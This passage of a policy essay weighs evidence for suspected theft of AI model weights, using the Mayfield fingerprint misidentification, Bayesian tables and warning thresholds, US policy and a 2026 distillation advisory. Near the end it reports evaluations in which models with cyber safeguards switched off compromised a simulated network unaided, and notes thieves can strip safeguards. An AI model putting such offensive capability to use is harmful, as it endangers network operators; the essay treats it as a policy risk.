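Mayfield's fingerprint did resemble Daoud's. Green had charted 15 points of agreement, and FBI examiners later used ten of them to identify Daoud. The other five matched nothing on Daoud's finger. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that Green had begun to see features in the blurred print because they were in Mayfield's clear one. After looking at Mayfield's print, Green had also changed his reading of five of the seven features he originally marked, and four of those five original readings were right.

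The search made such a resemblance much more likely. A database search finds the closest prints among all the people on file, including innocent people whose prints an examiner could mistake for a match. One expert saw 25 to 30 mistaken identifications in 14 years on a certification board, and all but one began with a computer search. If detectives find a suspect some other way, the suspect's print is much less likely to resemble the other print so closely by chance.

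People disagree about how much the later checks contributed to the error. A panel of seven outside experts said that knowing Green's conclusion had "tainted" those checks. The inspector general did not find enough evidence to support the panel's claim, partly because the court's expert had no reason to defer to the FBI and still made the same mistake. But the head of the unit admitted that his respect for Green and Massey had biased his own review. He also said that he had not had to settle a single disagreement between an examiner and a verifier since 2001, though his unit had made thousands of identifications. That could mean that the first examiners were very careful or that the verifiers rarely challenged them.

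Four experienced examiners had now agreed on the wrong man. Their errors were not independent, because all four had compared the same two unusually similar prints. If the errors had been independent, and each examiner had a 1% chance of making one, the chance that all four would be wrong would have been 1 in 100 million. Running the same fingerprint test four times on a distilled model doesn't give independent results either, because whatever produced the first match will probably produce the others.

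The head of the unit conceded that the laboratory might have reconsidered the match more skeptically if Mayfield's background had been unremarkable, so the facts about his life were not independent confirmation either. Similarly, a developer could be less willing to question a match if it knows that the rival is a Chinese company already accused of distillation.

### How to test a suspect model

Screening many models raises the same problem as the FBI's database search. Bin Adil and Aamir count 2.9 million model repositories on the website Hugging Face. If all of them held unrelated models, a test with a 1% false positive rate would still report about 29,000 matches. Qiu and colleagues describe such tests as a preliminary screening before more resource-intensive checks. A developer that finds a suspect this way should run a different kind of test on it, because the match that drew attention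 to the model can't count as independent confirmation.

The person running the test should not know which model is the suspect. A colleague could give the tester access to ten models under code names, including the rival's model, some models known to be unrelated to the developer's model, and some known to be distilled from the developer's model. The tester would score all ten before learning which was which. Anyone who repeats the test should not know the first result. Code names are not always enough, since a model's output may reveal its real name.

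Automated tests leave less room for wishful thinking than blurred fingerprints do, but people still choose how to run them. Stemma, for example, has six templates for presenting its questions. Zhang and colleagues choose one for each model by checking how often it produces readable answers to 100 separate questions, without considering whether the answers match. If a tester instead tried all six on the suspect and reported the best match, a false positive rate of 1% could rise to as much as 6%. The developer should therefore fix the questions, the template and the threshold before anyone queries the suspect. Green's original seven marks were useful to investigators for the same reason, since they recorded what he saw before he knew whose print to look for.

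Comparisons with unrelated models show how much similarity is normal. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain statistics of the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued for days about whether that was high until someone compared it with unrelated pairs, which typically scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that its model derived from Alibaba's. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) raises a related concern that, without comparison models, a high score on a test for distillation may only mean that the sample is easy for most models.

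For stolen weights, the most useful controls would be models distilled from the developer's own. If most leading models have been trained on each other's outputs, clean controls will be hard to find on the open market, and the developer may need to train some itself.

The tester also needs to be able to report an inconclusive result. The inspector general thought the FBI's reluctance to use that category could push an examiner toward a false identification in a terrorism case. Bin Adil and Aamir's software reports a positive match only at a calculated probability of at least 90%, and labels results between 50% and 90% as suggestive. Even a positive result means only that the weights are consistent with derivation. *DistDNA* (2026) adds that anyone accused based on a fingerprint should be able to contest it.

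### Combining evidence about possession and derivation

So far the example covers only whether the rival's product derives from stolen weights. The rival might also hold a copy that no product uses. Suppose the chance of this is 3%, taken from the 98% for distillation and independent development. If the rival does hold an unused copy, its product would match about 19% of the time, the average for models that don't derive from stolen weights.

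Suppose also that the agent says only that the rival has the weights, and is five times as likely to say this if the rival has them, whether or not it uses them, as if it doesn't have them.

| Evidence | Weights in a product | Weights held but unused | Possession in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| Report | 8% | 13% | 21% |
| Report and match | 30% | 10% | 39% |
| Report and no match | 1% | 13% | 15% |

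(Because of rounding, the rows don't always add up exactly.)

A failed match only lowers the probability that the rival has the weights from 21% to 15%, because an unused copy would explain both the report and the failed match. If the government mainly fears that the rival will use the model for hacking, it should ask the agent for a sample of the weights instead of testing the product again.

An intelligence report and a behavioral match support each other best when the rival's product uses the stolen weights. The human source can say where the weights came from, which a behavioral match can't show, and analysts can use the match to check the source's claim about what engineers did with them.

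### The objection that the numbers are invented

Someone could reasonably object that all this arithmetic makes guesses look scientific. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper, 2026) gives an example from political science. A researcher has twelve pieces of evidence about why a democracy collapsed. Nine favor one theory, including a highly incriminating memo, and three favor another. If the researcher assigns a likelihood ratio of 5 to 1 to each ordinary piece and 50 to 1 to the memo, the combined ratio is 156,250 to 1. A colleague who assigns 1.5 to 1 and 2 to 1 gets about 15 to 1. The researcher is therefore nearly certain and the colleague only fairly confident, even though they agree about which theory each piece supports.

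One method is to count how many pieces of evidence favor a theory and how many favor its rival, then calculate a range for the likelihood ratio. It assumes that if the theory is right, more than half of all the evidence the researcher could have found favors it. If nine pieces favor the theory and three favor its rival, the likelihood ratio is about 21 when both theories are treated alike, and about 2.7 under the assumptions most favorable to the rival.

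This method would be hard to use for stolen weights. It starts by counting each piece of evidence equally, although a matching sample of the weights is far stronger evidence than office gossip. López and colleagues do let the researcher count one decisive piece more heavily. The method also treats the pieces as independent, so three versions of one engineer's story would count as three pieces. So far it compares only two theories, but the analyst needs to compare at least three.

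But an analyst can still use a range. The next table starts from the 32% that the match and the report gave in the original example and changes one assumption at a time. When a prior changes, the prior for independent development adjusts to keep the total at 100%.

| Assumption | Starting value | Range | Probability that the product uses stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of distilled models that match | 30% | 80% to 5% | 15% to 72% |
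| Likelihood ratio of the report | 5 | 2 to 20 | 16% to 66% |
| Prior for stolen weights | 2% | 1% to 5% | 19% to 55% |
| Prior for distillation | 60% | 90% to 30% | 25% to 48% |
| Share of derived models that match | 88% | 40% to 98% | 18% to 35% |
| Share of independent models that match | 1% | 5% to 0.1% | 31% to 33% |

The probability ranges from about 4% if the first three assumptions all take their least incriminating values to about 96% if they all take their most incriminating values. The critics are therefore right that nobody should quote 32% as a finding.

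The ranges are still useful because they show what the analyst should try to learn next. The match rate for distilled models matters most, and the developer could measure it with its distilled controls. The rate for unrelated models hardly matters here, although researchers have measured it carefully. The strength of the report depends on what the agent saw and how, which a case officer may be able to find out. The prior will probably remain a matter of judgment.

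## When the evidence justifies warning the developer

A government can privately tell a developer about a suspected theft long before it could prove one. How probable the theft must be to justify a warning depends on how much good the warning would do if the suspicion is right and how much harm it would do if the suspicion is wrong.

### How probable a theft has to be

Let p be the probability that someone has taken the weights, B the benefit of a justified warning and C the cost of a false one. Warning is better than staying silent when the expected benefit is larger than the expected cost:

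p × B > (1 − p) × C

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C / (B + C)

If B is twenty times C, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%.

A ratio of twenty is reasonable. Suppose a false warning makes 100 engineers spend two weeks hunting for a nonexistent intruder, at a cost of $2 million. If the developer's next model will cost $400 million to train, and a justified warning has a 10% chance of preventing its theft, that warning is worth $40 million on average. This is twenty times the cost of the false warning, not counting the harm a hostile state could do with the model.

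After a warning, the developer can search its logs before it deletes them, change passwords and keys that the thief may still be using, look for an insider and move its next model somewhere safer, though it can't get the stolen copy back. It should do all this whether or not the rival ever builds a product on the copy, so p is the probability that the weights leaked, not that a particular model derives from them.

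The cost of a false warning is mostly wasted work and some lost trust in the next warning. A warning can also expose a source or alert a thief, but these losses occur mainly when the suspicion is right. A fabricator has no secret position to lose, and if nobody stole anything, there is no thief to alert. They therefore mostly reduce B. If a justified warning is worth 20 times C but would cost the agency a source worth 15 times C, B falls to 5 times C and the threshold rises to 17%. If the source is worth more than 20 times C, even certainty would not justify a warning that exposes the source. (A genuine agent can also be mistaken about a theft, so some of this loss does belong in C.)

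B also depends on whether the developer learns anything new. In the earlier example, the probability that the rival had the weights was already just above the threshold, at 5%, before any evidence arrived. But an agency with nothing to report has no reason to warn a developer that already knows it is a target. If the benefit of a vague warning is only twice the harm of a false alarm, the threshold is 33%. So an agency needs stronger evidence to justify a vague warning than a specific one, although officials may feel that a vague warning is more cautious.

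### Warning as a way to find out

The developer holds most of the records that could settle the question, including its network logs, the order of its training data and the weights. An agency might spend months looking for a second source to confirm something that the developer could check in an afternoon. The agency can therefore ask the developer to check one thing before recommending a full response, such as replacing every credential and investigating staff.

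Suppose the developer makes the full response only if the check finds something. The value of asking is then:

p × d × B − (1 − p) × f × C − k

Here d is the share of thefts the check finds, f is how often it wrongly suggests a theft, and k is the cost of running it. The table assumes that B is 20 times C, f is 2%, and k is a twentieth of C.

| Share of thefts the check finds | Ask for a check above | Give a full warning above |
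|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.4% | 19% |
| 30% | 1.2% | 6% |

The 5% threshold came from comparing a warning only with silence. When a good check is available, the agency should ask for it at a much lower probability but hold back the full warning until the probability reaches 19%, because the check spares the developer most of the false alarms. A poor check makes less difference. The second row probably better describes a search of network logs, which a careful intruder can evade. Both rows assume that the check is quick. If it would take weeks, the developer should change its most important credentials in the meantime.

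A request can also reveal less than a warning. An agency could ask the developer to run a fingerprint test on five companies' models without saying which one it suspects. That would help protect the source and keep the tester's expectations from biasing the result, as the FBI examiners' expectations did when they misidentified Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint.

An agency could ask for even less by requesting only that the developer keep its logs. Suppose the agency puts the probability of theft at 10% and could wait four months for another source, which has a one-in-three chance of raising the probability to 30% and would otherwise clear the rival. Let C be the harm a warning does and B its benefit if the theft happened, with B about 21 times C. If the logs survive, waiting is worth about 1.8 times C and an immediate warning 1.1 times C. But if the developer deletes its logs after 90 days,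 B falls to 4 times C and waiting is worth less than 0.2 times C. Asking several developers to keep a year of logs would take some storage and reveal almost nothing about the agency's source, but it wouldn't protect against a thief who is still inside the network.

### What each kind of evidence justifies

A single report from someone with plausible access justifies at least a request for a check. In the earlier example, such a report raised the probability of possession from 5% to 21%, which is enough for a full warning on either row of the table. With a prior of 1%, the same report would raise the probability only to about 5%, and the agency should ask for a check first. A remark like "we have their model" might only double the odds. A rumor from someone with no known access doesn't yet justify more than going back to ask who told them.

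A report's detail can matter more than its source's honesty in deciding whether to warn the developer. If a doubtful source claims that a contractor copied the weights on 12 March, the developer can check what contractors did that day. By contrast, the records that would have exposed Curveball were in Iraq, where American analysts couldn't reach them before the war. A sample of the weights is also a reason to warn the developer, since only the developer can check it.

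An agency that sees a large amount of data leaving the developer's data center for an unfamiliar server should call the developer at once, even if nearly all such transfers turn out to be backups. An engineer may need only a few minutes to check, so the call is worth making even when the probability of theft is far below 0.4%. This evidence is also the most likely to arrive while the developer can still protect the weights. If the thief is sending the file slowly over five weeks, a call in the first week could keep most of it from leaving.

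Intercepted messages vary more in the response they justify. An engineer's ambiguous mention of another company's "parameters" justifies a request at most. A message that gives the exact size of the developer's file, or a label that appears only inside it, justifies a full warning.

A jump in a rival's capabilities does not by itself justify warning the developer, which can already see the same benchmark scores as everyone else. An agency should warn it only if the agency knows something that makes the jump harder to explain without theft, for instance that the rival has far fewer chips than people think. The agency could then ask the developer to run a fingerprint test on the rival's model.

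The developer is usually the first to find a fingerprint match, so it may be more useful for the developer to warn the government than the reverse. The government can then ask its agents about the rival, search messages it has already collected, and find out whether the rival distilled the model. In the earlier example, a match alone gave only a 9% chance that the rival's product used stolen weights, so the developer should report such a match as a reason to investigate rather than a finding of theft. It should also report how many models it tested and which did not match.

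The case for sharing is strongest when the agency and the developer each have half the evidence. In the example, the report and the fingerprint match together raised the probability of possession to 39%, which neither side could have calculated alone. With the report and a failed match, the probability was still 15%, so a failed fingerprint test is not a good reason to withhold a warning that an agent's report had justified.

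### False alarms, vague warnings and alerted thieves

With a threshold of 5%, most warnings near the threshold will be false. If an agency gives ten warnings that each have a 5% chance of being true, there is a 60% chance that all ten are false, even if its estimates are perfect. A security team that has spent ten fortnights on false warnings may ignore the eleventh. If the team does only half of what it should, B halves and the threshold rises to about 9%.

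The agency can reduce the damage from a false alarm by including the probability in its warning, because a developer told "about one in ten" has less reason to feel misled when it finds nothing. The agency should also tell the developer if it learns that a source was lying, which the Pentagon's intelligence arm failed to do properly with one of the sources who seemed to support Curveball. These measures probably won't keep a tired team attentive forever, so an agency that has already raised several false alarms should ask for small checks and save the full warning for better evidence.

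Analysts also have good reason to be vague, because a rival that learns what the agency knows may work out who told it. But a developer can do little with "a foreign state may have your weights". The usual compromise is a tear line in the secret report. The text below the line leaves out the source so that more people can read it. *Duty to Warn*, DHS's 2018 instruction to its intelligence staff on threats to people's lives, has a section on producing tear lines.

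A useful tear line for stolen weights would name the date, the system or the model to check. For example, the agency could ask the developer to look at transfers from one storage system in the second week of March, without mentioning the engineer at the rival who heard about them. Even that could endanger the engineer if only three people at the rival knew the date. The agency could then ask about all of March, or about several storage systems. The developer would have more to search, but software does most of the searching.

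Sending the warning anonymously would protect the source further, but the developer would be less likely to believe it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015) gives an example. In 1995, a heavily armed CIA team in northern Iraq knocked on an American missionary's door to tell him that Iran had marked him for death. The team said it was from the State Department, and the man was incredulous. A developer's security team presumably gets many anonymous tips, so it would be more likely to believe an official it already knows.

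A warning can also reach the thief. If an insider copied the weights, they may be on the team that would search the logs, much as the KGB had an agent among the American codebreakers. The agency should therefore tell only one or two people at the developer, preferably with security clearances.

Investigators may prefer not to warn the developer, so that a suspect doesn't destroy evidence. In the W88 case, Wen Ho Lee downloaded nuclear weapons secrets while the FBI was trying not to alert him, which shows the risk of staying silent for long. Silence is easier to defend if someone is watching the suspect closely and can step in, which at a private company usually requires the company's help.

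### What U.S. policy promises

The White House has promised to share information with AI companies, but the promise concerns distillation rather than stolen weights. On 23 April 2026 its Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum NSTM-4, signed by its director, Michael Kratsios. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) lists four government commitments: to share information with American AI companies, help them coordinate with each other, work with them on best practices and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

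According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the first commitment covers attempts at unauthorized, industrial-scale distillation, "including the tactics employed and actors involved". The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* notes that the memorandum is a policy statement, not a binding regulation. The White House did not respond to a security magazine's request for more details, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*.

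The promise covers distillation, as does the advisory that NSA, CISA and FBI published in September 2026. Developers need the government's warning least on this problem. Toner told the Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had detected distillation on their own services, though agencies can still help by identifying who is behind the accounts. But a developer may have no sign that someone copied its weights, and an intelligence agency could easily be the first to hear of it.

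President Trump's June memorandum on AI and national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), is broader. In it, he gave defense, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies to help secure the country's most advanced AI. These partnerships "may include sharing threat intelligence" and help with vetting staff. A tip about stolen weights would fit that description, but the memorandum doesn't mention weights and gives companies no right they could enforce in court.

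A bill before the U.S. Congress comes closest to a rule for warning developers. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a three-year pilot program in which the NSA's AI security center would share intelligence with leading AI developers. The bill's definition of threat information includes signs that someone has compromised a developer's network or the confidentiality of an AI system, which should cover most evidence of stolen weights. The NSA would have to write procedures for removing secrets from what it shares, and the bill suggests using tear lines and company staff with security clearances.

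The pilot would cover only developers that serve the intelligence agencies or the Defense Department. A developer could use a warning only to detect, prevent or reduce malicious foreign activity, and would need permission to discuss it with anyone except the intelligence agencies and other companies the program covers. The bill would let the NSA share what it knows but would not require it to warn anyone.

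A 2015 directive normally requires U.S. intelligence agencies to warn the intended victim when they have "credible and specific information" about a planned killing, serious injury or kidnapping. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still lists the directive. FAS explains that an agency can stay silent if a warning would unduly endanger its sources or methods. An agency that learned of a plot to kidnap one of a developer's engineers would therefore usually have to warn the engineer, but no published U.S. rule appears to require it to tell the developer that someone has stolen its weights.

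Other bills would provide general guidance instead of individual warnings. According to SC Media, one would have the NSA write a security playbook that is expected to cover the theft of weights. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a more recent bill, which is again about distillation.

Congress is also considering rules for what developers share with the government. A House bill on model theft would create a voluntary, confidential channel for companies to report attempts to extract their models' abilities, according to Just Security. The Senate's pilot would keep what companies share out of public records and preserve its trade-secret protection, which would remove one reason for a developer not to report a fingerprint match.

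The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the largest models to tell the Commerce Department about any theft of their weights or unauthorized access to them, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The summary doesn't mention suspected thefts, so a developer with a fingerprint match and no sign of a break-in might not have to report anything.

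Developers can also warn each other, which matters if the same contractor or software flaw exposed several of them. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet agreed in April to share information about Chinese-linked industrial espionage through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But Just Security cites a Bloomberg report from the same month that the companies were sharing little about distillation because they were unsure what antitrust law allows competitors to tell each other.

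## When the evidence justifies telling the public

A mistaken public claim is much harder to undo than a mistaken warning to a developer, which an agency can retract with a phone call the next day. Colin Powell used Curveball's story at the United Nations in February 2003, and the intelligence agencies didn't withdraw it until more than a year later, after the war had started.

A public statement can also hurt people who had nothing to do with a theft. Gordon (2026), in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*, describes how investors may have reacted to Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. If the release of a strong Chinese model can move markets, news that such a model ran on stolen weights probably could too. The accused company could lose customers, and Chinese companies now have many. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*,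 report that Chinese models had led American ones in weekly usage on the industry tracker OpenRouter for 19 weeks. The company could also face sanctions. Just Security has already proposed several kinds for distillation, including the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to listed foreign companies.

### How much to say

Officials can warn the public without making a full accusation. They can issue a general alert that advises people to prepare for attackers with very capable AI models but doesn't mention a theft. They can go further with a statement of suspected theft, saying that someone may have copied a particular developer's weights. The most serious step is to name the thief.

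The formula for private warnings, p > C / (B + C), applies here too, but the harms are different. The numbers in this table are invented, and one unit is the harm done by a needless general alert, which is mostly wasted precautions.

| Statement | Benefit if someone stole the weights | Harm if nobody did | Better than silence above | Better than the next milder statement above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
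| General alert | 12 | 1 | 8% | |
| Suspected theft | 20 | 10 | 33% | 53% |
| Naming the thief | 30 | 90 | 75% | 89% |

The last column compares only the extra benefit with the extra harm. Naming the thief, rather than reporting a suspected theft, adds 10 to the benefit and 80 to the harm, so the threshold is 80/90, or 89%. This is the more useful comparison, because officials who can't justify an accusation can still say something milder.

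The 89% figure applies only if no one but this rival could have stolen the weights. If officials are certain that someone stole them but unsure who, the probability that this rival did it must be about 92%.

In the earlier example, an agent's report and a fingerprint match together gave a 39% chance that the rival had the weights. That is far more than is needed for a private warning and enough for a general alert, but not enough to justify announcing a suspected theft. The probability that the rival's product used stolen weights ranged from about 4% to 96%, depending on three assumptions. Officials who disagree about assumptions like these could usually still agree to warn the developer, but they would often disagree about whether to accuse the rival.

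### Evidence that outsiders can check

Even officials who are 95% sure should hesitate to accuse a rival publicly if nobody outside the government can check any of the evidence, because they may persuade hardly anyone even if they are right.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 5% chance that the rival's model derives from stolen weights, and the government announces that secret evidence proves it. The outsider expects the government to make this claim 90% of the time when it is true and 30% of the time when it is false, since officials make mistakes and sometimes have political motives. The announcement is therefore three times as likely if the claim is true, which raises the outsider's estimate to 14%. If independent laboratories instead report a fingerprint match that is 20 times as likely for a copied model as for any other, including a distilled one, the estimate rises from 5% to 51%.

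Disbelief also makes the accusation less useful, because allies may refuse to join sanctions and customers may keep buying. If the benefit of naming the thief falls from 30 to 10 while the harm stays the same, the confidence needed to choose it over silence rises from 75% to 90%.

Outsiders who are allowed to check the evidence can also catch the government's mistakes. The Llama3-V dispute ended within a week because anyone could examine both models. By contrast, few people could examine Curveball's claims, and those who doubted them mostly voiced their doubts in secret.

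An agency usually can't publish an agent's report without endangering the agent, and readers couldn't question the agent anyway. A matching sample of the weights is easier to publish, since a hundred numbers would reveal almost nothing about the model. But outsiders would have to trust the developer that the numbers were in its file, and trust the agency that the sample came from the rival.

A fingerprint test is better public evidence than intelligence reporting because other people can repeat it. But a rival that sees the test questions can train its model to answer them differently. This doesn't matter if the rival has published the model's weights, since anyone can keep a copy and test it later. If the rival only sells access, it could change the model before others repeat the test.

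A developer could write several sets of questions in advance and deposit them with a third party. Independent laboratories could then run all the sets in the same week. The developer would publish one set with its results and keep the others for the rival's next model. The laboratories should also publish results for models known to be distilled from the developer's own model.

The best substitute for publishing secret reporting may be a review by a panel of outsiders with security clearances, like the one led by Admiral Jeremiah that examined the W88 damage assessment. The public would still have to trust the panel, but its members would have less at stake than the officials making the accusation.

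### The Sony attribution

The U.S. government faced this problem after hackers attacked Sony Pictures in November 2014. The attackers wiped thousands of the company's computers and leaked its emails. They later threatened cinemas that planned to show *The Interview*, a Sony comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader.

On 19 December the FBI announced that North Korea was responsible and published a short summary of its technical evidence. The malware resembled code that the FBI had previously linked to North Korea, and it contained internet addresses that had communicated with known North Korean ones. The tools were also similar to those used in a 2013 attack on South Korean banks and media companies. The FBI said it could not share everything because it had to protect its sources and methods.

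Many security researchers were unconvinced. Marc Rogers, a prominent critic, pointed out that hackers copy each other's code and that many people could have used the same addresses. The security company Norse blamed a group that included a former Sony employee. FBI director James Comey answered the doubters in January 2015 by revealing that the attackers had sometimes forgotten to hide their location and had connected from addresses that only North Koreans used.

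Later that month, David Sanger and Martin Fackler reported in the *New York Times* that the NSA had been inside North Korean networks since 2010. According to their sources, evidence from this access had persuaded President Obama that North Korea was responsible. Obama had already blamed North Korea in public and imposed sanctions. In September 2018 the Justice Department unsealed a criminal complaint of more than 170 pages against a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, which gave outsiders far more to examine.

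The critics were probably wrong about who did it, but they were right that the first summary proved little. The FBI had published the evidence it could safely release, not the evidence that had convinced the president. A government that learned of stolen weights from an agent could easily do the same by publishing only a fingerprint match. Even if the agent's report was true, experts would correctly reply that distillation could explain the match.

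The criticism also put pressure on officials to reveal more. North Korea learned from Comey's answer which mistake to avoid next time, and from the newspaper report that the NSA had been in its networks. An agency that must protect its source should therefore decide before the first announcement how it will respond if nobody believes the claim.

At least everyone could see that someone had hacked Sony. With AI weights, the public might doubt that a theft had happened at all.

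### The advisory of September 2026

The U.S. government has come closest to publicly accusing a rival of holding stolen weights in advisory AA26-251A, which the NSA, CISA and FBI published on 8 September 2026. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls it the government's most detailed public account so far of how Chinese developers extract American models' outputs. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distillation but don't allege that any of them stole weights.

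The advisory states most of its claims without qualification. It describes distillation as the "critical core" of the companies' model development and says that Moonshot used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. It is more careful about Beijing's role, saying that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web points out that the government could have been aware of the distillation without directing it. American intelligence agencies' standards for analysts define "likely" as a probability of 55% to 80%, so if the advisory follows that scale, it leaves a 20% to 45% chance that the government didn't know.

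The entry on DeepSeek lists 12 American models and nine kinds of ability that the company allegedly extracted from them. Moonshot's entry lists 18 models. Neither entry includes query records, account details or comparisons of the models' answers, so a reader can't confirm that the distillation took place.

Some of the details can be checked, though, and a few look wrong. The agencies say that DeepSeek collected data for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025. But their list of the models it collected data from includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September. R1 came out in January, before either of them. DeepSeek may have used the newer data for a later version of V3, such as V3.2, but then the agencies' dates are wrong. The list for Moonshot also seems to count one Google image model twice, under its official name and its nickname,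 Nano Banana. These apparent errors make the claims that readers can't check harder to trust, though they don't refute the accusation.

The agencies also infer from the campaigns' scale and sophistication that distillation is central to how the companies build models. But scale only shows how much effort the companies made, which doesn't establish how much distillation helped them. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, one of the alleged victims, wrote that K3's performance could not "be explained away by distillation". The legal and policy publication Lawfare, which quotes Ball, reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert holds a similar view.

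Others soon repeated the accusation in stronger terms. The agencies had written that the distillation violated the American companies' terms of use and that Beijing was likely aware of it. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* called the distillation illegal and said Beijing "tacitly encouraged" it. The OECD's *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft of AI Models* (2026), an AI-generated database entry, describes the Chinese companies as copying the models themselves. If officials announced that a rival might possess stolen weights, many people would probably take this to mean that its products were stolen.

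### How the accused and the experts replied

None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. China's Foreign Ministry urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026). *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (Global Times, 2026) acknowledges that the ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, had not read the specific reports. The Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them. It also defended distillation as a common practice that American companies use.

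These replies are almost no evidence either way, because Beijing would probably have denied the accusation whether or not it was true. Chen and Li, writing in the state-run Global Times, made a better point when they complained that the agencies had provided no evidence.

A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, had given a more specific reply in July, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, first accused the company of distilling Fable 5. Xian said that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Two weeks is far too short to train such a model from scratch, but it might be long enough for a final round of training on Fable's answers. Anthropic could help settle the question by publishing the dates of the suspicious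 queries.

Shen also reports that several AI experts called the July accusations "political" and "reckless". They objected to the lack of justification and argued that a model's outputs are not copyrighted, so using them is not theft of intellectual property. In *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, Klaassen (2026) accuses the government of a double standard. A week before the advisory, the Justice Department had argued in court that American companies may train on copyrighted text without permission.

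Breaking into a company and copying its weights is plainly a crime, so an accusation of weight theft would avoid that objection. But the theft might be even harder to prove in public, because the developer may have no record of it.

The timing gave critics another reason for suspicion. The advisory appeared shortly before planned talks between President Trump and Xi Jinping. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that the White House's April memorandum came just before Trump's trip to Beijing. The agencies may have had innocent reasons for the timing, but an outsider who suspects a negotiating tactic will give the accusation less weight.

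It is also unclear how much publishing the names helped the American developers the agencies meant to protect. The agencies recommended detecting suspicious use, subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, and sharing information. The developers could do all of this without a public list of names. Naming the six companies seems more useful for putting pressure on them, and according to The Next Web, advisories like this one tend to come shortly before talk of sanctions.

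The government had reached this point in stages. The April memorandum blamed unnamed entities, mainly in China. A State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. A government that suspected a theft of weights could also move in stages, but it should have stronger evidence at each one.

### The case for speaking early

The best reason to tell the public before the evidence is conclusive is that other people may be in danger. Someone with stolen weights can remove the safeguards and use the model to break into computers, and the people who run those computers could prepare if they knew.

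Recent tests by the UK's AI Security Institute give some idea of the danger. They used Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

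Because the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the results are a fairly good guide to what a thief could do, though they don't show what an ordinary customer could do. They may overstate the danger to a well-defended company, because the simulation had no security team on watch and a setup error gave the model a head start.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organizations to reassess their resilience now. This general alert was justified whether or not anyone had stolen the models.

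A theft would leave people less time to prepare. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports the AI Security Institute's finding that models with published weights trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to 10 months in 2025. If a thief gets a model six months before an equally good one is published, and the government spends four months confirming the theft, defenders lose four of the six months that a warning could have given them. The gap may be longer for the newest abilities, since the institute cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will match the latest jumps.

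Safeguards won't help much once open models catch up. CAISI, the American government's evaluator, notes that people who run such a model on their own computers can get around its safeguards. Organizations will therefore need the same defenses within months even if nobody steals anything, so a general alert that turns out to be unnecessary does little harm.

A hospital needs to know what kind of attack to expect and how soon, but not which company has the weights. The danger to the public is therefore a strong argument for an early general alert, perhaps with private briefings for hospitals and power companies, but a much weaker argument for naming a thief.

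People would probably take the danger more seriously if they heard that a theft was suspected than if they heard a general alert, but only at first. With the threshold at 53%, nearly half of the announcements made just above it would be false, and people would learn to ignore them as they do general alerts.

### The case for waiting

A false accusation could encourage people in Washington to assume that China's AI progress depends on copying. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent already says that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", according to Chan. If Bessent is wrong, American officials could spend years guarding weights and accounts while Chinese companies caught up through their own research.

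Toner told the Senate that distillation is "not inherently nefarious", and that academics often use it on companies' models in their research. If a government calls every kind of copying "theft", it will find it harder to get people's attention when someone steals a weights file.

Waiting also gives investigators time to look for better evidence. A public accusation could end some of this work, because the rival would probably look for the agent, delete incriminating messages and alter its product. A private warning to the developer is less likely to alert the rival and still lets the developer protect its next model.

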